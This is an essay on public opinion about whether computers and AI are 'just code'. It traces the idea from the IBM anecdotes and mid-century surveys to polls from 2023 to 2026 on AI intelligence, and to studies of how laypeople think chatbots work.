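McCorduck has better evidence from a later period. She remembers that in about 1981 IBM ran full-page advertisements in news magazines and *The New York Times* to assure the public that computers were big dumb machines that could never think. In 1983 a legislative assistant in Washington told her that IBM had approved of large government spending on new computers on condition that nobody called them AI machines. That April, at a party, she met Ralph Gomory, IBM's senior vice-president for science and research.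 He denied that the company was biased against AI, but conceded that until a few years earlier it had not seen much potential in symbolic reasoning programs, which work by applying rules to statements. McCorduck later decided that he was right and that IBM had taken AI very seriously despite its advertising.

This kind of testimony calls for caution. Garvey (2018) points out that insiders and developers wrote most of the history of AI, usually from a narrowly American perspective. Mirowski (2003), in *McCorduck's Machines Who Think after Twenty-Five Years*, accuses McCorduck of passing over remarks that did not suit the history she had in mind. For example, she did not follow up when J. C. Shaw told her that he had seen AI as a way past the limits of operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. Mirowski's complaint is about a different part of her book, but the IBM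 story is the kind that insiders enjoy repeating. IBM's general campaign of reassurance is well documented. The instruction to its salesmen may be real, but the evidence for it is mostly recollection. A sales manual or internal memo from the 1950s would be stronger.

### What the early surveys measured

In 1963 Robert S. Lee asked about 3,000 American adults to respond to a series of statements about computers, and he published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. Some statements were about what computers could do for science, business and space exploration. Others were about whether computers could think as a human being does, and whether there was something strange and frightening about them. Lee used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of statements that people tend to answer similarly.

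Lee found two attitudes toward computers, which he called the "beneficial tool of man" perspective and the "awesome thinking machine" perspective. They were separate dimensions, so knowing that someone thought computers useful gave little clue to whether that person was also awed by them. A respondent could score high on both, for example by being glad that computers guided rockets and uneasy that they seemed to think.

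This result matters for the IBM story because a campaign could have convinced every American that computers were useful without reducing their awe of the machines. Neither dimension measures the "just code" belief. People who denied that computers think might have believed that programmers do all the thinking, or they might never have seen a computer do anything impressive.

*Time* magazine and AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, ran another national survey in 1971. It was probably the "major national attitude survey" behind a short article in the magazine *Computer*, *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972), whose title gives the main result. In 1975 the hobbyist magazine *Creative Computing* asked people whether they agreed that "a person cannot escape the influence of computers" in the United States. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward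 Computers in Society* (1976) reports that 92% of adults agreed and 4% disagreed, virtually the same percentages as in the AFIPS and *Time* survey.

That 92% need not reflect a fear of losing control. Someone who keeps getting a wrong electricity bill can't escape the influence of computers, even if the billing program is doing exactly what its programmer wrote. The questionnaire printed in Creative Computing (1976) came closer to the idea that computers only follow orders with the statement "Computers are a tool just like a hammer or lathe." Even so, a person might agree with it because tools do nothing by themselves, or because tools are good or bad depending on who uses them.

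The most direct early figures on machine intelligence come from a survey for the Government of Canada (1972). In it, 60% of respondents saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine and about one in five saw it as "another appliance". Only 16% saw it as an intelligent machine, and fewer than half of those, or under 8% of all respondents, thought it more intelligent than the average person. Respondents were judging the computers of the day, and the majority judged them correctly. They were also comparing the computer with an average person rather than with the engineers who built it, so the figures do not show how many people thought a computer could never surpass its makers.

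Some French-speaking respondents described the computer as a "super machine", and specific knowledge about computers was markedly lower in Montreal than in Toronto. People may be more in awe of machines they know less about, but the evidence is weak because the two cities also differed in language and many other ways.

### How people used the saying

By the late 1970s some computer enthusiasts rejected the idea that computers only follow orders. In an article in a Creative Computing anthology (1977), one writer attacked "the stupid computer myth", the view of the machine as an "obedient intellectual slave" with no abilities beyond its instructions. The writer considered this myth even more persistent than the belief that computers only do arithmetic, and more damaging because it constrained people's thinking.

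Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, studied how people used such ideas in conversation. For *The Second Self* (1984), she interviewed and observed children and adults who played with computers, programmed them or worked on AI. Children argued about whether electronic games were alive and whether a game that kept winning could cheat. Some answered that a toy had no ideas of its own because its ideas came from the person who programmed it. Adults often used the line "it only does what you program it to do" to separate people from machines when they discussed whether a mind might itself be a kind of program. Others conceded that computers could think but said that feeling made humans special, so they could still believe that people were superior without relying on superior intelligence.

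Turkle's interviews show what people used the saying for, but not how many believed it. People who know that a machine runs on instructions also don't always treat it that way. McCorduck describes how Andrei Yershov, a well-known Soviet computer scientist, visited Stanford in 1965 and tried Doctor, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. Yershov knew he was typing to a computer, but he began telling it his worries about his wife and children while his embarrassed hosts stood around him.

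### Where the belief might have come from

The "just code" belief was in print by 1946, when almost nobody had seen a computer, and Lovelace had written something close to it a century earlier. IBM therefore cannot have invented it, though it could have spread it. So could teachers, journalists and programmers, many of whom had no reason to protect IBM's sales.

Using the machines could also have taught people that computers only follow orders. Anyone who wrote a short program on a home computer in the early 1980s found out within minutes that the machine did exactly what they had typed, including the mistakes. William Chace, an English professor at Stanford, told alumni in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (1984) that after using an IBM PC he found computing power "more limited and less awesome" than he had once thought, though also more capable. The rule that people drew from such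 experience was a good one for the software of the time, because nearly every program they met had been written by hand.

The surveys cannot separate these influences. Lee's interviews took place seventeen years after ENIAC's unveiling and about a decade after IBM began its campaign, and there is no earlier measurement to compare them with. Later researchers asked different people different questions. Even if awe had clearly fallen between 1963 and 1984, the cause could equally have been the advertising or millions of people starting to use computers.

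## How many people think AI can become smarter than people

Pollsters ask how AI compares with people now, or whether it will become smarter than them one day. YouGov has asked these questions repeatedly, mostly in the United States. Pollsters seldom, if ever, ask whether a creation can be smarter than its creator.

The answers still give a rough upper limit on how many people believe that creators must stay smarter than what they create. If these believers assume that people will go on making AI, they should deny that AI will ever be more intelligent than people. Others will deny it for unrelated reasons, such as expecting progress to stall, so there should be fewer believers than deniers. The limit is only rough because a believer could think that AI will outdo most people but never the engineers who built it. It also depends heavily on how the poll question is worded. In polls taken within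 a year of each other, the share of Americans who doubted that AI would overtake people ranged from 23% to 61%.

### AI compared with people today

In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults whether AI currently thinks better or worse than various kinds of people. Thirty-three percent said it thinks better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. "Better" led "worse" by 2 points for the average computer programmer and by 1 point for the average college professor. The margin of error was about 4 points, so all three results are close to ties.

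Of the questions in these polls, the one about programmers comes closest to comparing AI with its creators, but the comparison is loose. The average programmer did not build the AI, and the people who did worked in large teams. A respondent could rank AI above the average programmer and still believe that no AI could match the team that built it.

The answers also depended on what respondents thought of the people in the comparison. Some 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 19% said worse, while for Barack Obama the figures were 37% and 27%. Democrats and Republicans were both much more likely to rank AI above the other party than above their own. Of the 14 individuals YouGov asked about, including the respondent, only the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson ranked ahead of AI. More Americans therefore placed AI above themselves than below, which suggests that most of them don't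 take human superiority for granted.

One result suggests that people disagree about what thinking is. AI led the average toddler by 45 points, so at most about 72% of respondents said that AI thinks better, and more than a quarter did not. Presumably few of these remaining respondents believed that a toddler knows more facts or writes better essays than AI. They may have meant that a toddler has a mind and a computer does not.

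Seven weeks earlier, Americans had rated AI much lower. In the Economist/YouGov poll of May 29 to June 1, 2026, 43% considered AI's thinking and reasoning abilities worse than those of humans, 21% considered them about the same and only 17% considered them better. Opinion could have shifted between the two polls, but the share choosing "better" nearly doubled, which is a large change for seven weeks, so the wording probably contributed. The earlier poll's "humans" may call to mind the best that people can do, whereas "the average person" in the July poll is a lower standard. Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents in July also compared AI with people in general at answering questions that need complex reasoning, and AI still led by 33% to 28%. However, answering questions is a narrower task than reasoning as a whole, and people have seen chatbots do it well.

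Both polls were about the present, so neither directly measures what people believe machines could become. A person can find today's AI unimpressive and still expect it to become smarter than everyone within ten years.

### Facts, reasoning and creativity

Lovelace thought that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything, and many Americans still see originality as AI's weak point. In the July poll, 44% said AI was better than humans at answering questions that require factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. For questions that require creativity, 25% said it was better and 37% said it was worse. Responses for complex reasoning fell in between.

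YouGov (2026) found a similar but smaller gap when it asked 1,099 American adults that spring how much they trusted AI. 47% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 38% trusted it that much to create original ideas. Trust differs somewhat from a judgement of ability, because a person could think AI's ideas are good but distrust them because they suspect it of copying artists.

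In another poll, YouGov asked how AI compared with professionals at ten kinds of work. AI rated best in translation, where 42% said it was better than professionals and 22% said worse. Respondents were almost evenly split on creating software, the work of AI's own makers, with 29% saying better, 27% worse, 24% about equal and 20% not sure. They rated AI poorly in visual art (20% better, 42% worse) and writing television scripts (14% and 48%), but also in driving (16% and 54%) and diagnosing medical conditions (20% and 43%), which don't require much originality. Respondents may have rated AI lower where a mistake could injure someone. AI rated worst in therapy (11% and 58%).

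These judgements are changing slowly. The polling company Gallup asked about several tasks in both 2023 and 2026, and its report *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows that Americans still think AI does worse than people on all of them. The share who thought so fell by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for medical advice, mostly because more people answered "about as well" rather than "better". The share who rated AI as better rose only for homework help, from 26% to 29%.

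### Whether AI will overtake people

The survey question closest to the belief that creators must stay smarter than what they create is how likely AI is to eventually become more intelligent than people. YouGov asked this of 20,810 American adults in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and 1,132 in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025). In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adults more broadly whether any technology would become more intelligent than people.

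| Poll | Subject | Already is | Likely | Unlikely | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI | 6% | 57% | 23% | 15% |
| March 2025 | AI | 13% | 47% | 24% | 17% |
| February–March 2026 | Any technology | 19% | 46% | 23% | About 12% |

Only the 2023 row required inferring which share belongs to which answer. The order used in the table is much more plausible than the 2025 order, which would mean that 27% of Americans already rated AI as more intelligent than people in 2023 and that this share then fell by half over two years of rapid progress.

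On these figures, about three in five Americans think AI will become more intelligent than people or already has. Under a quarter think this is unlikely, so at most that share consistently believes that creators must stay smarter than what they create. Including everyone who was unsure in March 2025 would raise the maximum to 41%.

The comparison with the Economist/YouGov poll shows how much answers depend on whether the question is about the present or the future. In mid-2026, 17% said that AI reasons better than humans. In early 2026, 19% thought some technology was already more intelligent than people, and another 46% expected that to happen.

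Researchers have found similar expectations with other wordings. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research company Public First, found that 55% of Americans expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s, and 28% thought one already existed. The 28% is higher than any figure in the "already is" column, probably because equalling people is easier than surpassing them. When Dupont and colleagues asked about an AI ten times as intelligent as a human, fewer people thought it already existed and somewhat more thought it never would.

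None of these questions defines "intelligent" or "smart", and people understand the words differently. Over 40% of the people Dupont and colleagues surveyed thought that no AI could match human intelligence unless it could feel emotions. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 83% agreed with a statement by Pope Leo XIV, shown without his name, that AI cannot know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Someone who counts such understanding as part of intelligence can deny that AI will become smarter than people while expecting it to outperform them on every exam and in every job. They would give the same poll answer as someone who believes creators must stay smarter than what they create, but for a reason unrelated to who made the AI.

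Some researchers avoid the problem by asking about tasks. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, part of a 2018 American survey, asked for the probability that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of this by 2028. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (November 2026) is narrower because it concerns problems that the best human mathematicians can't solve. The theorem-proving program EQP had solved one such problem in 1996. Later events can prove a "no" to this kind of question wrong, unlike a claim about intelligence in general.

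### What has changed since 2022

By March 2026, YouGov had reported in the headline of another article that the share of Americans who think computers are more intelligent than people had doubled since 2022. The headline is about computers as they are now, so it doesn't show that twice as many people believe machines can surpass their makers. The doubling also doesn't show how common the view is, since a share can double from 5% to 10%.

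The polls on whether AI will eventually become more intelligent than people support the same conclusion. The share answering "already" roughly tripled between 2023 and 2026, though some of the last increase may have come from changing the question from AI to any technology. The share answering "unlikely" stayed at 23% or 24%, so the new "already" answers seem to have come largely from people who had expected it to happen later. Each poll surveyed different people, however, and shifts into and out of the "unlikely" group may have cancelled out. Still, that group did not noticeably shrink during three years in which chatbots became part of everyday life. Its members may be firmly convinced that machines can't overtake people, or they may define intelligence in a way that no chatbot could satisfy.

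*Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (Our World in Data, 2026) notes that few surveys of this kind repeat the same question over time. YouGov does so twice a year with a question about robots, and Our World in Data publishes the American results from January 2021 onwards. Respondents choose the statement they most agree with: that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, that robots will be able to become so in the future, or that they never will (Our World in Data, 2026). The first option is a poor measure of what people think of AI, because "most robots" includes vacuum cleaners and welding arms. Someone who considers the best language models smarter than any human should still reject it.

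YouGov also asks the question in Great Britain, surveying about 2,000 adults each time (*How intelligent Brits think robots are*). In October 2023, half of respondents thought robots would be able to develop higher levels of intelligence than humans, 19% said the opposite and 18% didn't know, according to TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (2023). These figures are close to the American ones, even though the British question was about robots.

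### The contradictory answers of October 2025

An October 2025 poll seems to contradict all this. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely five predictions were to come true at some point in the future, and a majority called each one likely.

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
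| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will be advanced enough to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

At least 24% of respondents, give or take a point for rounding, must have thought it likely both that AI would become too advanced to control and that it would never surpass human intelligence. Uncontrollable AI seemed likely to 63%, and only 39% called it unlikely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Even if all of the 39% were among the 63%, the other 24% called both predictions likely. The true overlap could be as high as 61%, and it would be about 38% if the two answers were unrelated.

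Not all of these people contradicted themselves. Two incompatible predictions cannot both be more likely than not, but "somewhat likely" can mean a one-in-three chance, so someone torn between two futures might reasonably use it for both. The shares who answered "very likely" add up to only 47%, so it is possible that nobody gave that answer to both predictions. The predictions are also not strictly incompatible. Computer viruses already escape control without being intelligent, and a million copies of an AI no smarter than a person might do so too. But the prediction about losing control gives AI's intellectual advance as the cause, which fits badly with the idea that AI will stay below human level.

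Jerry Hildenbrand's Android Central column about the poll, *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'* (2025), shows how one person can give such answers. He wrote that "machinery is not intelligent", that "it's all code", and that only the people who program it think and learn. This is the "just code" belief, combined with a good deal of the belief in the maker's superiority. Yet he would have answered mostly as the majority did, and he thought AI could lead humanity towards extinction, which he expected to happen through people using AI to deceive one another. His view is coherent, but a pollster could not tell that from his answers alone.

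The March 2025 poll gives a stronger reason to doubt the October result. In March, 24% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people. In October, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The early 2026 poll again found 23% doubtful. It is far more likely that the form of the question changed the answers than that opinion swung so far and then swung back.

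One possible cause is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some people do it out of politeness, some to finish quickly, and some because reading a claim makes them think of reasons why it might be true. This bias would have raised the share of people expecting AI to overtake humans in March and the share thinking it never will in October. The usual remedy is to give a random half of the sample the opposite statement, or to make people choose between opposing statements. YouGov's robot question uses the second method, so a habit of agreeing favours neither side, and only 19% of the British public said that humans will always be superior.

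Agreement bias may raise agreement with every statement by some points, but it cannot be very strong, because Americans reject some statements about AI. In the Economist/YouGov poll, only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% disagreed. In *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a survey from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, 59.4% agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that nobody should cross, but only 39.7% agreed that it will let people control nature in ways they shouldn't.

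The wording of the October predictions probably had a larger effect. The first one joins two claims, that AI "will continue to improve" and that it will never surpass human intelligence. Almost nobody doubts the first claim, and a respondent who reads quickly may agree with the whole sentence because of it. The second claim is vague because "human intelligence" could mean that of an average person, a genius or everyone working together, and AI might surpass one of these but not another. A respondent could even have interpreted the term differently from one prediction to the next.

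A third cause is that some respondents had no settled opinion. The question about the five predictions had no "not sure" option. Other questions in the same survey did, and 13% of respondents were unsure about AI's effect on humanity and 17% about its effect on their own lives. People without a view had to make one up on the spot, and they may have treated each prediction separately. But there were too few of them to explain the October result. If everyone who was unsure in March had called "never surpass" likely in October, along with everyone who doubted that AI would overtake people, the total would have been 41%. The other 20 points must have come largely from people who would have said that AI would overtake people or already had, if asked the question the other way round.

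The fifth prediction, that AI will destroy humanity, produced a similar oddity. Although 53% of respondents called it likely, only 47% answered "mostly negative" when asked about AI's effect on humanity. So at least 6% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative. Answers to a list of dramatic predictions are a poor guide to settled beliefs, for the frightening predictions as much as for the reassuring one.

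Polls that let people say they are unsure are better evidence, but they aren't neutral either. Asking how likely AI is to become more intelligent than people suggests that it might, and agreement bias would then lead the polls to undercount doubters. The safest estimate is that more than a fifth but less than half of Americans are doubters. At most some of them believe that creators must stay smarter than what they create, and no poll has separated them from the rest.

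### Age, party and experience with AI

Younger Americans rate today's AI more highly than older Americans do. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 48% of adults under 45 said AI reasons about as well as humans or better, and 38% said worse. Among those aged 45 and over, 31% said as well or better and 47% said worse. Age made much less difference to expectations about its future. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 65% of adults under 30 called it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, the same share as among those aged 65 and over. Among those aged 30 to 64, the share was a little under 60%.

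Republicans seem to combine a higher opinion of present AI with a firmer belief that it will never surpass human intelligence. In the Economist/YouGov poll, they split almost evenly, with 42% saying AI reasons as well as humans or better and 43% saying worse, while Democrats and independents leaned towards worse. In July, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to rank AI above most of the public figures. Yet in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 29% of Republicans called it very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, against 19% of Democrats and 18% of independents. When "somewhat likely" answers are included, Republicans and Democrats were level at 64%. The polls did not cover people's reasons, and the finding about AI never surpassing humans needs repeating with better wording than the October question had.

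Americans who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that it beats humans at factual knowledge, at complex reasoning and at creativity. Regular use may reveal abilities that other people have not seen, or people who already think highly of AI may use it more. Republicans also use AI more than Democrats do, so differences in use could explain part of the party difference.

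People who have worked in the technology industry are the group closest to AI's creators. In early 2026, 54% of them thought it likely that a technology would eventually become more intelligent than people, compared with 46% of all adults. They were about as likely as others to think it had already happened (20% and 19%). Most of them have probably never trained an AI model, but experience of building technology does not appear to make people more confident that its builders will stay smarter than it.

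## How people think AI works

What people expect AI to become probably depends partly on how they think it works now. Someone who thinks a chatbot recites answers that people wrote for it has more reason to doubt that it could ever outthink those people than someone who thinks it learned its abilities from an enormous amount of text.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 American adults how chatbots work, and made the full dataset public. Mishra (2026) analysed the data in *How do people think AI works?*. Most people knew what chatbots are for, with 86% saying that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but far fewer knew how chatbots do this.

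| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How does AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% |
| | Programmers wrote down rules for how to write | 33% |
| | People typed in answers to millions of questions | 23% |
| What does it do when it answers a question? | It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| | It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
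| | It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| | A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The 33% who chose rules written by programmers come closest to the "just code" belief. Another 23% thought people typed in the answers, so 56% in total believed that people had written AI's abilities into it by hand, which is true of a conventional program but not of a trained model.

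Some of these people were guessing. The four answers to the second question add up to 100%, so nobody was recorded as "not sure", yet 42% of respondents had never used a chatbot. If blind guesses were spread evenly over the four answers, they could account for at most 6% of respondents on each, because only 6% chose the person in the background. That would leave at least 39% who really picture a database. The true figure could be lower, since people who don't know will often rule out the silliest answer before they guess.

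Using chatbots seems to teach people little about what happens when they ask a question. Among regular users, 27% said a chatbot answers by guessing words and 44% said it uses a database, almost the same as for everyone. Frequent users and college graduates did better on how AI learns, however. Older people tended to choose rules written by programmers, and the youngest adults were the most likely to choose reading. That fits with older people having learned about computers when nearly all software was hand-written, but Mishra does not separate age from education or use.

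Among respondents, 39% thought AI had learned by reading and only 28% thought it answers by guessing words, so at least 11% believed the first but not the second. Many of them may imagine that AI stores what it has read and fetches it later.

### What each picture implies about AI and its makers

The idea that chatbots follow a script gives the most support to the belief that creators must stay smarter than what they create. If people wrote every reply in advance, a chatbot couldn't answer any question better than its writers could. Some participants in the FrameWorks Institute's 2020 interviews with 25 Americans reasoned this way. When they thought about caring for patients or children, they assumed that AI could handle only a set number of situations. Because every patient and child is different, they concluded that AI would always be inadequate.

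Even if an AI only followed a script, its writers would be ahead of it only as a group. A script written by a doctor and a lawyer would contain better answers overall than either could give alone. The idea that AI follows a script was once roughly right, since earlier chatbots followed strict, hard-coded rules, according to a video script used in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

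The belief that programmers wrote the rules an AI follows sounds similar, but it gives less support to the idea that creators must stay smarter than what they create. A rule applies to cases its author never considered, so Deep Blue's engineers could write a program that beat them at chess.

Picturing AI as a database can lead to opposite conclusions. If AI only looks things up, somebody must already have known each answer, so AI can't discover anything. But no programmer knows more than a small fraction of what such a database would contain, so the machine would know far more than its builders. Which conclusion people draw depends on what they mean by intelligence. When the FrameWorks Institute's participants equated intelligence with storing and retrieving information, they considered AI naturally superior, because one person can remember only so much and a computer can draw on the whole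 internet. When they equated it with sentience, including creative thought and feeling, they ranked humans higher. One participant found the idea of robots caring for children or the sick as unrealistic as "a dress made of water".

Word-guessing is the most accurate of the four answers, but it can also make AI seem unable to surpass people. The reasoning is that a model that imitates human writing can at best match that writing, and will probably be about average. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists this as a misconception. A model learns how likely each continuation is in a given context, and what users see also depends on how the product chooses among the likely continuations.

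A machine could outdo every person it learned from just by predicting what they would write. Suppose a model learns from many writers who have answered the same ten questions. On each question, 60% of them are right, and the rest make different mistakes, so that no wrong answer is given by more than 10%. The average writer gets six questions right. If the model picks answers at random in proportion to how common they are, it will also average six. But if it always picks the most common answer, it will get all ten right, although perhaps none of the writers did. This method fails when most writers share the same mistake, and it can't produce an answer that nobody gave.

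Finally, the 6% who thought a person writes each reply were not picturing a machine that could surpass anyone.

People don't necessarily draw the conclusions that their picture of AI suggests. Mishra breaks the answers down by age, education and use, but not by what people expect AI to become. A comparison with another poll suggests that how people think AI works is only loosely connected to what they expect of it. In the Searchlight survey, 66% thought chatbots look up answers or follow a script. Five months earlier, YouGov had found that 24% of Americans thought AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people and 17% weren't sure. Even if all of those people were among the 66%, about 25% of Americans would still have held that view of chatbots while thinking AI would become more intelligent than people or already was. The two polls had different samples, so this is only an estimate,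 but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a figure this large.

Some of that 25% may count a vast memory as intelligence. Others may not connect how AI works today with what it will become. The FrameWorks Institute's participants assumed that AI constantly progresses and concluded that robots would eventually surpass human capabilities. That reasoning doesn't depend on any belief about how AI works, so correcting such beliefs might not change what people expect.

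### In people's own words

Cheng's team asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___", since closed questions can suggest answers to people. The team recruited about 1,000 people a month through an online panel, in 12 of the 16 months from May 2023 to August 2024, and discarded answers that seemed to be written by a chatbot. Software grouped the remaining 11,790 metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 types.

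The most common types of metaphor were a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each), a computer (7%) and a library (5%). Search engines and libraries, the metaphors closest to a database, total only 14%, whereas 45% chose the database from Searchlight's list. Some of that 45% probably had no picture of their own and chose the database because it seemed plausible. But a metaphor can also obscure what a person believes about how AI works. One participant wrote that AI is like a professor "because it always has the answer", which could describe either a mind or a very good index.

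One participant came close to saying that makers are superior to what they make, writing that the aim of AI is the perfect thinking machine, "Or at least as perfect as imperfect humans can create." This person treated the makers' flaws as a limit on what they make, but didn't say that the machine can't be smarter than they are. An imperfect machine can still be better than its makers. The 4% who compared AI to a child chose a metaphor that suggests the opposite of the maker's superiority, since children often outgrow their parents.

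The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Cheng's team measured this by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each metaphor better than "it". People compared AI more often with teachers, friends and assistants, and less often with computers and search engines. Yet a year after the last of these answers, the database was still the most popular choice in Searchlight's survey. People's feelings about chatbots may have changed faster than their ideas of how chatbots work.

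Focus groups suggest some of the ways people form their ideas about AI. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed discussions about how chatbots work. Participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and compared chatbots with familiar objects. Each of these methods can mislead. For example, typing a question into a box and getting an answer feels like using a search engine, however the answer is produced.

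People also lack words for what happens between a question and a chatbot's answer. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* observed weekly chatbot users in the United States and India and asked them to explain what they were doing. Participants spoke of chatbots "thinking" and "reading". Some meant this only as shorthand, but others meant it more literally and assumed that a chatbot had read and understood every source it linked to. One Indian participant called chatbots "nothing but a library".

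Children have similar ideas. *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sorts pupils' answers to open-ended questions into three groups: AI as something that isn't technology, AI as human-like, and AI as a machine with preinstalled knowledge or intelligence. Earlier studies of pupils had also found the last two. These children never typed programs into a 1980s home computer, so that experience can't be the only source of the belief that people put a machine's knowledge into it. They may have learned it from adults, or it may be the easiest guess. Older pupils in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students regarding the concept of generative artificial* compared AI to a friend, a wise person and a brain. One explained that, like a brain, it "collects data and makes it meaningful", which combines a human organ with something close to a database.

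### Obedient and independent at once

The Searchlight survey suggests that many people see AI as a machine that returns what others put into it. The FrameWorks Institute's 2026 summary of American mindsets seems to describe a public with different views. In the mindset it calls "AI versus humans", people see AI as opposed to humankind, overlook the role humans play in designing and using it, and think it is much more independent than it is. In another mindset it describes, people see AI as an objective tool, so they blame any harm on whoever misused it.

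A third group of researchers, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024), interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts for *Reflection of Its Creators*. The public and the experts both described AI by comparing it with traits they considered distinctively human, and when they discussed ethics, they did see AI as something that people make and use. The sample may help explain why these findings differ from the FrameWorks Institute's. Of the 25 members of the public, 20 had at least a bachelor's degree and nobody was over 59, whereas 14 of the FrameWorks Institute's 25 participants had finished college and four were 60 or older. Jensen and colleagues also asked what "ethical AI" meant, which encourages people to talk about makers and users.

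Much of the conflict is only apparent, because a person can believe both that programmers wrote all of AI's rules and that AI now runs without human help. Similarly, engineers decide every step of a washing machine's cycle, and the machine then does the laundry without them. The Searchlight questions were about where AI's answers come from, while "AI versus humans" is largely about who is involved once AI is at work.

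The interviews and the survey overlap in one belief, that AI returns what people put into it. The FrameWorks Institute's participants spoke of data being "fed" into AI, which then "spits out" a result, and they gave little thought to what happens in between. Some said that "qualified specialists" should enter the data so that people could trust the results. This is close to the belief that people typed in the answers, and it leaves out training. Without training in the picture, it is easier to see AI as a filing cabinet of specialists' answers, or to think it acted on its own when it does something nobody entered.

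Some combinations of these beliefs do conflict, since a machine that can only recite a script can't decide to turn against its makers. There is evidence that one person can move between such different pictures. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025) studied how people reacted when ChatGPT answered with nonsense. Participants who had seen it as a soothing, polite entity suddenly saw it as an obscure "alien", or as a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. According to a summary of the findings in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), people with a background in computer science or long experience of chatbots treated the nonsense as an error and carried on, while novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord.

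The novices, then, may stop believing that a machine is obedient once it misbehaves. But not every failure has this effect. In the 2020 interviews, people attributed AI's mistakes to "glitches" and still thought it more accurate than humans. Those participants were mostly imagining medical tests and police software, and a wrong test result doesn't look like disobedience.

People evidently also think of different examples of AI when asked about work than when asked about everyday life. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national surveys in which Americans defined AI in their own words. Workers asked about AI in the workplace stressed efficiency and automation, whereas people asked about everyday life thought of many different technologies. The two surveys had different respondents, so they don't prove that any one person's definition changed with the setting.

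Age differences also hint that the same person can see AI as both code and human-like. Older Americans were more likely than younger ones to say that programmers wrote the rules, and in Cheng's data they were also more likely to describe AI in human terms. The two results could come from different older people. But if the "just code" belief kept people from seeing AI as human-like, one would expect the groups where it is most common to use human metaphors least.

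People can also describe AI in human terms without thinking that it has a will. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) found that laypeople call AI socially intelligent mainly because of what they can observe, such as a pleasant manner or a fitting response to someone's mood, and not because they assume it has intentions. In Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a September 2025 survey of 353 Americans, 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it doesn't and 16% were unsure. The margin of error was almost 7 points.

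Many people, then, probably hold both pictures and switch between them depending on the question, the setting or the machine's latest answer. This would also help explain the October 2025 poll in which at least 24% of respondents expected AI both to become too advanced to control and never to surpass human intelligence. How many people hold both pictures is unknown, because none of these studies used both sets of questions with the same large sample.

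### How far "it's just code" is true

A chatbot is partly ordinary code. Lin describes a trained model surrounded by other software. When a user sends a question, that software combines the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some retrieved documents into an input for the model. The model turns the input into a list of possible next words, each with a likelihood. A selection rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Filters may then check the result before the user sees it, or the software may treat it as a command, such as a request to search the web. Programmers write most of the surrounding software and can read and change it.

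Retrieved documents make even the database picture partly true. On a test of up-to-date facts, GPT-4 was 32.6% to 49% more accurate when it could draw on retrieved text. Models also sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. But the model still has to write the answer, and it may get it wrong even when it has retrieved the right document. Someone who pictures an exact lookup has no reason to expect such errors. In the Searchlight survey, only 51% knew that chatbots can make things up.

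Sceptics are also right that a model doesn't rewrite itself while it chats, since its numbers stay fixed during ordinary use. When a chatbot seems to remember someone from last week, the surrounding software has usually saved some text and inserted it into the new conversation.

After the basic training on text, developers also shape a model's behaviour on purpose by training it on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of its answers. This changes the same numbers that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though many people imagine it as a filter on top of a neutral machine.

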